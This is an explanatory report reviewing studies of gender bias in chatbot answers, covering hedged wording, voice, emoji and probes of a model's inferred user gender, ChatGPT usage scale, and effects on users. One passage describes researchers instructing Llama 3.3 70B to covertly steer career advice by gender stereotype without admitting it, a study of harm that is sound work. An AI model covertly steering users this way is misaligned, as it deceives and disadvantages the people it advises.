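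The pattern varied by model. Only GPT-4's emails were significantly shorter for the women's version. They also used a more varied vocabulary, perhaps only because shorter texts repeat fewer words. Mistral's job applications barely differed, and neither Mistral's nor Gemma's resignation letters differed at all, though 27 letters are too few to detect a small effect.

GPT-4's answers to the women's and men's requests were about equally polite, even though the women's requests contained 7 to 60 times as many polite phrases. The answers also scored about the same for "clout", a measure of how confident and authoritative a text sounds.

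To compare wording with names, Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The name made no significant difference to any measure of complexity in any type of document, while the wording still affected emails and job applications. This fits OpenAI's low figures for names, but names may still have an effect, because a test of this size could easily miss differences as small as those OpenAI found in 100,000 pairs.

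The effect of wording was clear, but too small for a reader to notice in a single application or email. In the test with names, GPT-4's job applications averaged a grade of 13.7 for the men's version and 13.3 for the women's. For emails, the averages were 9.9 and 9.6.

Some letters may have been much worse than the averages suggest. Dobson (2026), in *When 'I think' costs you*, quotes Van Koevering as saying that some responses were so bad she "couldn't believe the model would suggest it". The paper doesn't count such cases, but it includes a small test in which GPT-4 judged which writer seemed more competent in 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters. It chose the men's version 25 times and the women's version 11 times, and rated 67 pairs as ties.

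#### Whether the models only copied the user's style

Van Koevering and Field tested whether a model writes plainly to someone who hedges just because it copies the user's style, and they conclude that simple copying can't account for the gap. The complexity of a request to GPT-4 explained at most 34 percent of the variation in the complexity of the answers, and its formality explained at most about 8 percent of the variation in their formality.

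This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because answers vary for many reasons, such as the job or the recipient, and the gap between the two versions is only a small part of that variation. Copying could therefore explain most of the gap even if it explains little of the total variation.

The researchers' other test is more convincing because it examines the difference in complexity directly. They counted the hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives in GPT-4's answers, and estimated how much of the difference came from GPT-4 copying these features from the user. For most measures of complexity, copying explained little or none of the difference. So GPT-4 did more than repeat these features, although it could still have copied something the researchers didn't count.

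#### How realistic the requests were

A more serious problem is that the women's requests looked artificial. Three people rated, from 1 to 5, how closely a sample of requests resembled real ones. Real requests averaged 4.37 and the men's versions 4.33, but the women's versions averaged only 3.35. The models may therefore have reacted partly to the odd writing.

The women's versions also contained far more of these features than most people use. The women's versions of the rewritten email requests averaged nine hedges, compared with about three in the men's. Only about 5 percent of ordinary WildChat prompts written in full sentences contain hedges, and fewer than 1 percent contain a tag question. The study is therefore better evidence that heavy hedging can affect an answer than that a single hedge does.

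How a model writes in a feminine style also depends on how the prompt describes that style. Advertising researchers had GPT-5 write requests for a list of birthday gifts. For half the requests, they specified traits such as hedging and politeness without mentioning gender. For the other half, they specified how feminine or masculine the writer should be. Strengthening the traits made the requests longer and less analytical, with fewer long words. Raising the stated femininity mostly made the tone more positive and added words such as "chic". The test covered only how GPT-5 writes requests, but it suggests that GPT-4's rewrites reflect a list of traits more than how women write to chatbots.

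All four models are also old now, and two are much smaller than the models behind the main consumer chatbots. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Answers that follow real conversations

Researchers can avoid artificial rewrites by using what people actually typed. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Oxford researchers took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They gave Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B each conversation followed by the same questions about health, law, government benefits, politics and pay, then compared the answers by the gender each person had reported.

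Llama 3 and Qwen3 were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for a government benefit, although the question contained all the relevant details and gender didn't affect eligibility. Llama 3 was more likely to give women legal answers that favored their side of a dispute. Only Llama 3 recommended higher salaries for women, and no average salary difference was much above $400. Qwen3 was less likely to advise non-binary users than men with the same symptoms to seek medical help.

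So a model can treat women and men differently without being given a name, and the difference can favor either. The cause is less clear, because the researchers didn't separate writing style from subject matter, and some people may have stated their gender outright. The conversations also came from an existing dataset, whose creators had told people to discuss their values or a controversial topic in some of them. Those conversations probably revealed more about the person than a request for a recipe would.

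For the yes-or-no questions, the study measured changes in the probability of a "yes", so a shift from 80 to 75 percent would count even though most users would get the same answer. The results are good evidence that a conversation's history affects later answers, but they don't show how often a woman would get a different answer.

### Requests for code

Programming is a useful test because a program either passes its checks or fails them. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how women and men ask for code and what they get in response.

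The researchers first collected real coding chats from 28 people. The women hedged more and used more personal pronouns, and "can you" was their most common two-word phrase, but both sexes mostly wrote in an indirect, conversational way. A language model trained to guess the writer's gender was right about 62 percent of the time on new prompts, compared with 58 percent for always guessing "male".

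In the second study, 59 people solved programming tasks with a chatbot of their choice. Women's and men's solutions passed the tests about equally often and had similar quality scores. Language models then reviewed the code and approved 70.6 percent of the women's submissions and 62.9 percent of the men's. The gap ranged from about 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 16 for the Llama models that the company Groq hosts.

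Janzen and colleagues call this a bias in favor of women, but their evidence is weak. The 1,067 reviews covered only 97 programs, each reviewed 11 times, so a few unusually good or bad programs could have produced much of the gap. The women and men had also written different programs, so the reviewers may have reacted to something the quality scores didn't capture.

The researchers in the third study wrote the requests themselves, using words such as "efficient" for the men's style and words about clarity and collaboration for the women's. Some versions also introduced the user as Jack or Sarah. In every version, between 54 and 57 percent of the programs passed their tests. But the women's style produced longer programs that scored as easier to maintain, while the men's style produced more compact ones with better scores for coding style.

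This is reassuring for users who want working code. It may also explain why wording seems to matter more for letters. A code test doesn't detect whether the user said "maybe", but an employer may respond to the tone of the resulting letter.

### Reading the user's presumed gender inside a model

Researchers look for a model's guesses about the user with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a trait from the model's internal activity. Comparing answers can't show whether the model has formed such a guess. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for age, gender, education and social class in Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from 2023.

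To train the gender probe they needed chats from users of known gender. They had none, so they asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to invent 2,400 conversations with male or female users. After each conversation they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the model's internal activity at that point, a list of 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability:

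P(male) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 2.75 means a 94 percent chance that the user is male. In training, the computer adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the known genders as closely as possible. Chen and colleagues tested the probe on 480 conversations not used in training, and it was right 94 percent of the time.

They also changed the guess directly. They used a similar probe to find a direction in the model's internal activity that ran from male to female, then pushed the activity along it while the model answered 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for a woman and which for a man in 93 percent of cases. So Llama 2 held information about the user's gender in a form that could affect its answers.

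The researchers chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on gender, so the experiment doesn't show how often the guess matters in ordinary use. Because a model invented the users, the probe may also have learned what a stereotypical woman or man talks about. Chen and colleagues originally included non-binary users but removed them, partly because the invented chats mixed gender identity with sexual orientation.

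### What one emoji does

In *What gives you away*, published in August 2026, a blogger used the same kind of probe to test which details of a message reveal something about the user. The blogger edited 48 neutral messages about travel, cooking, work and other everyday subjects, one feature at a time, to make 520 pairs. The main model was Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone.

Adding an emoji changed the gender estimate more than any other edit. Measured against the effect of random edits, adding an emoji scored 23.4 and telling the model something about oneself scored 14.2. Emotional wording and slang also had clear effects, while British spelling and written-out contractions had almost none. In 15 percent of the relevant pairs, the emoji flipped the estimate, always from male to female.

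The emoji's position hardly mattered, since moving it to the middle of the message kept 89 percent of the effect. The blogger repeated the experiment on three other open models. The emoji's score was 22.4 on Gemma 2 9B but only about 10 on the other two, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The scores can make the effect sound larger than it was. The emoji moved the probe's score by 0.62 on average. A neutral message started at about 2.75, or 94 percent male, and a shift of 0.62 toward female would lower that to about 89 percent. Most messages therefore still read as male, and those that flipped presumably started closer to the middle or moved much further than average.

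#### The turbulence example

The blogger also gives one example of an emoji changing an answer. When a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, the probe classified the user as male with 88 percent confidence. With one emoji added, it classified the user as female with 90 percent confidence, and the answer included more about anxiety and reassurance. The blogger then kept the emoji but shifted the model's internal activity back toward male, and the extra material on anxiety disappeared.

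The example suggests that the presumed gender changed the answer, but one example can't establish this, and the blogger warns against reading much into it. Emoji also flipped the model's estimate of the user's mood in half of all pairs, so the answer may have reflected apparent worry rather than presumed gender. The push toward male also went well past the starting point, to 99.8 percent, and may have suppressed emotional language in general.

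#### The male default

Readers of the post questioned the probe, which rated "My husband and I" as 97 percent male, slightly more than "My wife and I", and "as a mum of three" as only about 50 percent female. The blogger explains that "mum of three" and "dad of three" moved the score equally in opposite directions, but the score started so far toward male that "mum" only brought it to the middle.

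One reader suggested that this starting point could come from the probe rather than the model. A probe's baseline depends on its training examples, so it might correctly show which way an edit moves the estimate but be wrong about where the estimate began. The blogger replied that the training examples included equal numbers of women and men. When asked outright after one neutral message, the model also answered "male" 78 percent of the time. But in further checks the probe's estimate was "male" more often, 85 percent of the time, and the blogger accepts that the probe may add some bias.

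The objection matters for the 15 percent figure. The same emoji would flip many more messages to female if the true starting point were neutral, and fewer if it were even further toward male. The finding that emoji move the estimate toward female doesn't depend on the starting point.

#### How much an emoji reveals about people

An emoji gives a model only weak evidence that a user is a woman. *Through a Gender Lens* covered 401 million messages that 134,419 Android users in 183 countries typed between December 2016 and February 2017. A program could infer a user's gender from emoji alone with 81 percent accuracy, but it used up to three months of that person's emoji.

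A single message reveals far less about the sender's gender. Women use emoji in only a slightly larger share of their messages than men do, so if both send the same number of messages, 53 percent of messages with an emoji come from women. Adding an emoji should therefore move the score by about 0.14 on the probe's scale. In Llama, it moved the score by 0.62 on average, more than four times as much.

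The comparison suggests that the model overreacts to emoji, but it is rough because people may use emoji differently with chatbots than with friends, and women use some emoji much more than others. A man who adds a smiley to a question about flying is slightly more likely to be taken for a woman, and if the turbulence example is typical, he may get comfort when he wanted information.

### Voice

Users can leave out emoji more easily than they can hide their voice. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that process speech directly, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio. The study used 1,370 clips of everyday speech, pairing each clip of a man with one of similar length in which a woman of similar age and accent said the same words.

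After each clip, the model had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker. There were 12 pairs of jobs, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", and 12 pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional". The researchers summed up the choices in a log odds ratio:

log odds ratio = ln[(men given male terms × women given female terms) ÷ (women given male terms × men given female terms)]

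Zero means that the speaker's gender made no difference, and a positive number means that the choices fitted the stereotypes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ratio for jobs, 0.63. If it chose male and female terms equally often overall, it would pick the stereotypical job for about 58 percent of speakers, compared with a neutral 50 percent. When it read the same words as text with a typical man's or woman's name attached, the ratio was 0.23, or about 53 percent. Voice increased the bias in nearly all the models, but on average by much less than in Gemini.

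Models that were better at recognizing a speaker's gender also showed more bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified gender correctly about 99 percent of the time, while Voxtral and Llama-Omni did no better than chance and showed no significant bias. Voice generally made bias worse, but GPT-4o Audio, which refused to guess the speaker's gender, was the exception.

Pitch seems to be an important part of the cue. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the stereotypically female job for 50 percent of the lowest-pitched voices and 68 percent of the highest. When the researchers lowered the pitch of the highest voices to match the lowest, the difference in the adjectives the model chose disappeared. So a man with a high voice could get some of the same treatment as a woman.

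The researchers asked the models to describe the speakers, not to help them, so these results show what the models associate with a voice but not whether women who speak to a chatbot get worse help. Users may still object to a chatbot guessing their gender. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Holtermann and colleagues, 43.6 percent said they would avoid a voice chatbot that inferred traits such as gender to shape its answers.

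#### A test in which voice added little

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (October 2026) reached a different result with eight speech models. Each model received a spoken sentence and chose how it should continue, with one option that fitted a stereotype about the speaker's gender and one that contradicted it. The researchers then repeated the test using only a transcript.

Hearing a woman raised the share of stereotypical choices by only 2.1 percentage points on average, and hearing a man lowered it by 1.4. Five of the eight models chose the stereotype about women more often from the transcript than from the woman's voice. The models identified about 95 percent of female speakers when asked, so a failure to recognize women doesn't explain this result. Most of the stereotyping came from the language model that processes the words.

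The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. The October test included only open models, whereas the strongest effect in the earlier study came from Gemini. Voxtral, which was in both studies, showed a small voice effect each time. The tasks also differed. Asking a model to describe a speaker makes the voice relevant to the answer, whereas a model can continue a sentence without using the voice. Continuing a sentence is closer to ordinary use, though the October test used synthetic voices, which may carry weaker cues than real ones.

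The October test also found a problem for men. In one part, the user asked a health question and told the model to choose between an answer for women and one for men based on the user's voice. The models chose correctly for 83 percent of female speakers but only 32 percent of male speakers. They also tended to choose the women's answer when given only a transcript, so they seem to have made little use of the voice. Here, a man would get the wrong advice because the model failed to use his gender when asked.

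Neither study tested the voice models that ChatGPT uses now.

### Whether a wording effect is gender bias

A privacy tool that deletes a user's name clearly leaves other signs of gender in place, and a company that tests only names can miss differences caused by wording or voice. People disagree more about what to call the effect of wording, because it applies to anyone who writes that way, man or woman. Dobson makes this point about the letters, and Van Koevering and Field accept that their results would hold for a man who hedges.

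They still see it as a matter of gender, because women on average hedge more, usually without thinking. A woman can't easily avoid the effect, and telling her to write more directly makes her responsible for fixing the software. In employment law, a rule that applies to everyone can still count as indirect discrimination if it disadvantages women more than men. By that reasoning, nobody needs to show that the model guessed the user's gender.

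The opposing argument is that hedging is a poor proxy for being a woman, since a nervous graduate of either sex may hedge, and so may someone writing in a second language. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that models marked down hedged answers in simulated job interviews even when the content was equally good. That is unfair to everyone who hedges, and calling it gender bias could draw attention away from people who hedge but aren't women. *StabilityBench* (2026), a test of how consistent models are, uses hedges and similar wording as gender cues because models may associate them with gender, but its designers say they don't consider such features a true reflection of gender.

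Evidence from inside a model could help show whether it treats hedging as a sign of a woman, but that evidence is mixed so far. Van Koevering and Field trained probes on the same small Llama that the emoji experiment used. One probe distinguished the women's wording from the men's with 98.8 percent accuracy, and another distinguished women's sign-off names from men's with 71.7 percent. Both worked best at the same early layer, and the researchers suggest that the model may use wording as a proxy for gender.

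But they also report that the signals for wording and names were largely independent within that layer. If Llama inferred from hedges that the user is a woman, we'd expect the two signals to overlap. The result fits at least as well with a model that responds to the hedging itself, without inferring gender.

How much women lose overall depends on how often they use the wording compared with men:

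average gap = effect of the wording × (share of women's requests that have it − share of men's)

Suppose that the wording lowers a letter by 0.4 of a grade, about the effect found in GPT-4's job applications, and that it appears in 30 percent of women's requests and 20 percent of men's (the shares are invented). The average gap between women and men would be 0.04 of a grade, so a test comparing ordinary women with ordinary men would have to be very large to detect it. A woman or man who always writes this way would still get the full effect every time.

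Whatever the effect is called, Van Koevering and Field suggest that developers address it by training models to write for the person who will read the document instead of matching the style of the request. GPT-4 already did this with politeness. Someone who hedges when asking for a cover letter would then get the same letter as someone who doesn't.

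## How the number of users changes the stakes

At the low bias rate that OpenAI measured, a woman could use ChatGPT for years without her name causing a stereotyped answer, but the product as a whole would give hundreds of thousands of such answers a day. Quoting only one of these results is misleading. Both depend on usage figures that change quickly, and OpenAI measured the bias rate on older models.

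### Who uses chatbots and what they ask

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, equal to about a tenth of the world's adults. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item based on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the figure for December 2026 at more than 1.2 billion. Google's chatbot is similar in size, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Claude is much smaller. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* reports that it had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, but was growing by about 640 percent a year.

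The size of each chatbot's user base affects how to read studies that average across models. In the Harvard and MIT salary study, Claude's large gap pulled the average up to $5,820, while the GPT and Gemini models averaged about $2,900. If the tested models resemble the ones in the apps, an average weighted by users would be closer to $3,000.

People sent ChatGPT about 2.63 billion messages a day on consumer plans in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer daily count. If users still send as many messages on average, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.5 billion a day. The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, or lower, because so many users are new.

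Women now account for about half of this use. In the first months after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, about 80 percent of active users had typically masculine first names. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users with typically feminine names sent 42.2 percent of requests in July 2024 and 51.8 percent in September 2026. Together with the growth in messages, this suggests that women send roughly twelve times as many requests as they did in mid-2024.

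OpenAI infers gender only from first names that belong to one gender at least 95 percent of the time, so its data can't show how much non-binary people use ChatGPT. Survey results from the Pew Research Center differ slightly from OpenAI's. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that men and women use chatbots at similar rates but that men use them more often. Both findings can be true because Pew asked Americans about chatbots in general, while OpenAI counted messages to ChatGPT worldwide.

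The share of chats that seek advice depends on what counts as advice. Chatterji and colleagues classed 49 percent of messages as "Asking", in which the user wants information or clarification to inform a decision. A narrower category, practical guidance, covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. According to Rijo, it made up 28.1 percent of requests in September 2026, which would be about 1.3 billion a day. The 2025 study separates practical guidance from looking up facts because guidance depends on who is asking. A marathon's qualifying times are the same for everyone who looks them up, but a training plan varies with the user, so a chatbot's assumption about the user's gender can affect the plan more.

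In the 2025 study, 1.9 percent of messages, or about 50 million a day, concerned relationships and personal reflection. If chatbots blame men more than women for the same conduct, that bias would matter most in these chats.

### The same rate for one person and for everyone

Suppose someone sends ChatGPT 10 requests a day. Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15 percent of chats in 2024 and that the net stereotype rate was below 0.1 percent. The expected number of stereotyped differences in a year is therefore at most:

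10 × 365 × 0.15 × 0.001 ≈ 0.55

That is about one every 22 months. The average user sent fewer than four messages a day in 2025, and at that rate it would be about one every five years.

For all of ChatGPT, at an estimated 4.5 billion messages a day, the same rates give:

4,500,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.001 = 675,000 a day

That is about 246 million a year. The official count from June 2025 would give about 394,000 a day. The results change a great deal with the assumptions:

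| Chats with a known name | Net rate | One person, 10 requests a day | All of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.1% | 0.55 a year | 675,000 a day |
| 15% | 0.01% | 0.055 a year | 67,500 a day |
| 100% | 0.1% | 3.65 a year | 4.5 million a day |

The last row matters because ChatGPT can now use the name on a person's account, so the 15 percent figure may be far too low. That figure is an upper limit for the models and chats that OpenAI tested, but not for ChatGPT today. The calculation also leaves out cases where users reveal their gender through a statement, wording or voice.

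The estimate also counts every message as a separate request, though OpenAI measured the rate only on the first message of a chat. It assumes that the 15 percent of chats with a name contain 15 percent of the messages. And the rate comes from English requests that paying subscribers sent in late 2023 and early January 2024, but the estimate applies it to people using every language and plan.

The mix of requests has also changed. Writing fell from 34.1 percent of requests in July 2024 to 21.4 percent in September 2026, which may lower the rate of biased responses, since story writing showed the most bias. But help with programming, math and data analysis fell from 13.5 to 4.6 percent, which may raise the rate, because a user's name has little influence on those answers.

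Individual users may also be well above or below the average, depending on what they ask for. In OpenAI's study, the newer models produced stereotyped differences in less than 1 percent of stories, so someone who requests ten stories a day could get up to 5.5 a year, ten times the general figure. Someone who only asks for help with equations might never get one.

#### What the total counts

Each of the 675,000 is a difference between the answer a user got and the one they would have got with a typical name of the other gender. The total would be about half as large if we compared each answer with the one a user with no name would get. In the "ECE" example, Ashley got education projects about 50 percent of the time and Anthony 5 percent. If a user with no name got them 30 percent of the time (an invented figure), the name would have changed 20 percent of Ashley's answers and 25 percent of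 Anthony's, an average of 22.5 percent instead of 45.

The total counts stereotyped differences, not harms. A bedtime story whose heroine is a nurse counts as much as a response that suggests preschool crafts to an engineering student with a deadline. Eloundou and colleagues say they can't determine how the differences affect people in the real world, and multiplying by billions of messages doesn't show this either.

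### Whether errors cancel out

One argument for taking scale seriously is that human advisers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a population, while a chatbot gives everyone the same slant. We can divide any adviser's slant into two parts:

adviser's slant = slant that all advisers share + slant of this adviser

Suppose career advisers suggest salaries that are $2,000 lower for women than for men on average, but individual advisers range from $8,000 lower to $4,000 higher (invented figures). Some women would then be told a higher figure than a man would. If all the women instead used one chatbot that suggested $8,000 less to women, they would all tend to get the low figure. If the chatbot treated women and men equally, women would be better off on average than with the human advisers. Correcting a chatbot's bias therefore matters more when many people use it, but having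 many users doesn't make it more biased than people.

Switching chatbots helps with some biases but not others. All four models in the Harvard and MIT study recommended higher salaries for men, so asking another of them wouldn't remove the gap. In Bolzoni and Capraro's test with children's phrases, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Small 4 showed opposite biases. Asking the same chatbot repeatedly averages out the random variation in its answers but doesn't remove the bias.

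Human errors often don't cancel out either. Readers on the Reddit forum judged men more harshly in stories about friendship and relationships, so a man who asked more readers would mostly hear the same judgment again. To settle the argument, researchers would have to measure how much human advisers' biases vary, and nobody seems to have compared that with chatbots on the same questions.

### Whether memory carries a guess forward

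A wrong guess about a user affects one chat unless the chatbot has memory, in which case the guess could affect every later chat until the user finds and deletes it.

There is good evidence that stored names have this effect. Eloundou and colleagues supplied names through ChatGPT's memory and through custom instructions, and the gender biases from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.97). The most common single memory was the user's name. But users state their names, and there seems to be no published test of whether a chatbot that guesses from an emoji that a user is a woman saves that guess.

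Even if the chatbot applied its guess about a user's gender to every request, the effect on most people would be small at the rate OpenAI measured. Someone who sends ten requests a day would get at most three or four stereotyped answers a year. The effect could be larger for questions about pay, where the bias shifts a number in the answer, which the net rate would not capture.

Memory can also prevent bias. If ChatGPT remembers that Ashley studies electrical engineering, it doesn't have to guess from her name what "ECE" means.

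### Whether answers return as training text

The Gender Equity Policy Institute is right that chatbot text can get into the training data of later models, both through what people publish and through chats that users allow companies to train on. But that alone doesn't make the bias grow. A simple model shows what else would have to be true:

next model's slant = *r* × [(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *m*]

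Here *h* is the slant of human writing, *m* is the slant of the current model's output and *s* is the share of training text that the model wrote. Training multiplies the slant by *r*, which is below 1 if the slant shrinks and above 1 if it grows.

Suppose human text has a slant of 100 and a fifth of the next model's training text comes from the current model. If training removes two thirds of the slant, the first model, trained only on human text, would have a slant of 33, and the next would have a slant of 29. Training on chatbot text would then reduce bias, because that text is less slanted than the human text it replaces. If training instead amplified the slant by a fifth, the first model would have a slant of 120, and later ones would level off at about 126 rather than becoming more biased indefinitely.

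A feedback loop, in which one model's output influences the next model, may weaken some kinds of bias and strengthen others. Reinforcement learning reduced the stereotypes triggered by names in OpenAI's tests, which is a reason to expect the loop to weaken them. The one before-and-after comparison in GAMA-Bench found a larger gap in blame between men and women after post-training, so the loop could strengthen that bias. Neither study followed a bias through such a loop, and the feedback argument remains the least supported of the arguments about scale.

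### Whether a large total matters

A chatbot that handles billions of messages a day will produce a large total of almost anything. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4o mini's answer was simpler for the woman's name in 52.1 percent of pairs and simpler for the man's in 47.9 percent. If ChatGPT has the user's name in 15 percent of 4.5 billion daily messages, that 4.2-point difference comes to about 28 million answers a day, though each difference is trivial.

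Serious harms could affect many people even if they are rare. If one in a thousand of the 675,000 daily stereotyped differences led someone to lose money or miss medical care (an invented share), that would be 675 people a day. The real share depends on how often people act on what a chatbot tells them.

Scale matters more for some harms than for others. Lost pay adds up across people even if none of them knows about it. If a million women each settled for $500 a year less, they would lose $500 million a year between them. The harm from stereotypes is harder to add up this way, because each user sees only the answers they receive. A person who gets one stereotyped answer in five years probably learns little from it, though a story or advertisement that a chatbot helped write may reach many more readers.

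#### Compared with what

The total also says nothing about what people would have done without a chatbot. What matters for policy is closer to:

added bias = number of requests × (chatbot's rate − rate of the advice it replaces)

Even a biased chatbot can leave users better off than the alternative would have. In Mattson, Weng and Ren's study, both the chatbots' replies and human replies on Reddit favored women, so a man who turned from the forum to a chatbot may have been no worse off. The 2026 MIT study of medical questions gives a closer comparison. Changing or removing the patient's gender lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than the physicians', but GPT-4o had started slightly ahead, so the two still did about equally well. For a patient who can't see a doctor, the alternative may be no advice at all.

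The alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine. Schwartz (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* that, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry, ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Someone who looks up "RRSO" on a search engine can look through several possible meanings, but a chatbot may choose one for her.

#### One fix for everyone

A company can also correct a chatbot for all its users at once, which nobody can do for millions of managers, doctors and friends. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a recent example. OpenAI had instructed an earlier model to use names less often. After some users complained that ChatGPT had stopped using their names unless they asked, OpenAI admitted it had overcorrected and began rolling out a fix.

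The same episode shows how a central change can spread a mistake. That mistake was easy to catch because users could see that their names were missing, but they can't detect a stereotype that appears once in a thousand answers, or a salary figure that is $3,000 lower than a man would have got. Finding such biases requires comparing thousands of answers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would each have to do this for their own products before they could fix the biases.

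## Whether biased answers change what people think and do

A biased answer can harm a user's finances or health only if the answer differs by gender, the user notices or absorbs what it says, and the user then behaves differently. Most research on chatbots tests only whether the answers differ. The few experiments on people show that a slanted assistant easily changes what they write and that a biased recommendation can sway a choice between closely matched options. There is much less evidence that gender bias changes decisions, and nobody seems to have tested this with advice about the user's own life.

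### Writing with slanted suggestions

Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, tested whether people adopt an AI tool's suggestions and whether they act on them. They asked 672 Americans to read two equally strong résumés, from "Jennifer" and "John", for an entry-level financial analyst job. Participants then wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory, using an autocomplete tool built on GPT-4o. The tool's suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group got neutral phrases, another got phrases about warmth ("warm and friendly") and a third got phrases about competence ("courageous and decisive").

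Participants had to view suggestions at least eight times but were free to ignore them. They accepted 73 percent of the suggestions for Jennifer, and accepted phrases made up 39 percent of what they wrote about her. Compared with neutral suggestions, those emphasizing warmth added about three warmth-related words per hundred, or five in a typical evaluation. Suggestions emphasizing competence added as many competence-related words.

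Those few words changed people's impressions. On a seven-point scale from John to Jennifer, the warm suggestions moved friendliness ratings 0.42 points toward Jennifer and technical skill ratings 0.28 points toward John. Participants could see their own evaluations while giving these ratings, so some may only have been matching their ratings to what they had just written.

Their decisions changed less:

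| Suggestions for Jennifer | Chose to hire Jennifer | Average offer to Jennifer | Average offer to John | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.5% | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
| Warmth | 39.7% | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |
| Competence | 44.6% | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |

The differences in hiring were well within what chance would produce. Liu and colleagues conclude that competent suggestions eliminated the salary gap, because the gap was statistically significant in the other two groups but not in this one. That doesn't show that the groups differed from each other. Dividing each gap by its published *t* value gives a standard error of about $309 for the neutral group and $327 for the competence group. The two gaps differ by $628, and the standard error of that difference is:

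√(309² + 327²) ≈ $450

The difference is 1.4 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. People who accepted more suggestions didn't consistently make different decisions either.

The warm suggestions matter more for the question of harm. They made Jennifer seem friendlier and less skilled, yet she did about as well as with neutral ones. By the same calculation, the warm suggestions could still have widened the salary gap by up to about $500. With the competent suggestions, fewer participants thought they would enjoy working with her (126, against 149 in the neutral group). Liu and colleagues see this as a possible backlash against a woman described in terms usually applied to men.

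#### A model told to be biased

A stronger bias changed people's writing more. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, instructed Llama 3.3 70B to steer men toward typically male jobs and women toward typically female ones, without admitting it. They had 123 undergraduates write a career plan for an invented student, whose biography came in male and female versions that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some participants used the biased model, some a neutral version, and some no AI.

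The researchers called a suggested career stereotyped if more than 60 percent of the Americans working in it were the same gender as the invented student. By this definition, 71 percent of the plans written with the biased model were stereotyped, compared with 39 percent of those written with the neutral model and 45 percent of those written without AI.

Hossain and colleagues also used a classifier to count "agentic" sentences, which describe someone as independent or driven to achieve. In plans for women, the share of these sentences fell from 63 percent with no AI to 48 percent with the biased model. In plans for men, the share stayed above 70 percent and did not increase with the biased model.

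We estimate that about two thirds of the bias that the instructions added to the model's plans reached the students' writing. When the model wrote plans alone, the biased instructions widened the gap in agentic sentences between men and women from 2 percentage points to 34, an increase of 32. In the students' plans, the gap was 3 points with the neutral model and 24 with the biased one, an increase of 21.

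This is good evidence that an assistant's bias can carry over into students' writing, but weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, which haven't been told to stereotype. Each combination of assistant and gender had only about 20 plans. Students may also have copied sentences without believing them, and the careers they suggested had no consequences for anyone. If an assistant isn't biased, students may not pick up any bias from it. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2023 German-language study by Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues in which neither the assistant's suggestions nor the students' writing showed significant gender bias.

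### Whether beliefs change

Two larger experiments measured beliefs rather than writing, though neither involved talking to a chatbot. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had 459 Americans search Google for pictures. One group searched for people in various occupations, uploaded a picture for each occupation and estimated the average age of people in it. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating the same ages.

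People who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed an age 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. This figure overstates the effect of the pictures because participants chose which ones to upload. Someone who already thinks of librarians as young women may both pick such a picture and guess a low age. In the control group, people who associated an occupation with women already guessed 2.15 years younger. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of the pictures' effect.

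The evidence on hiring is weaker. Participants preferred younger hires for occupations associated with women. But this correlation comes from the control group, who hadn't searched for pictures of the jobs, so it doesn't show that the pictures caused the bias.

In the same study, ChatGPT wrote résumés that made women on average 1.6 years younger than men, with 0.9 years less experience. ChatGPT then scored the résumés, but no human employer read them, so this part of the study doesn't test whether the differences affect employers' decisions.

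#### Replies that counter stereotypes

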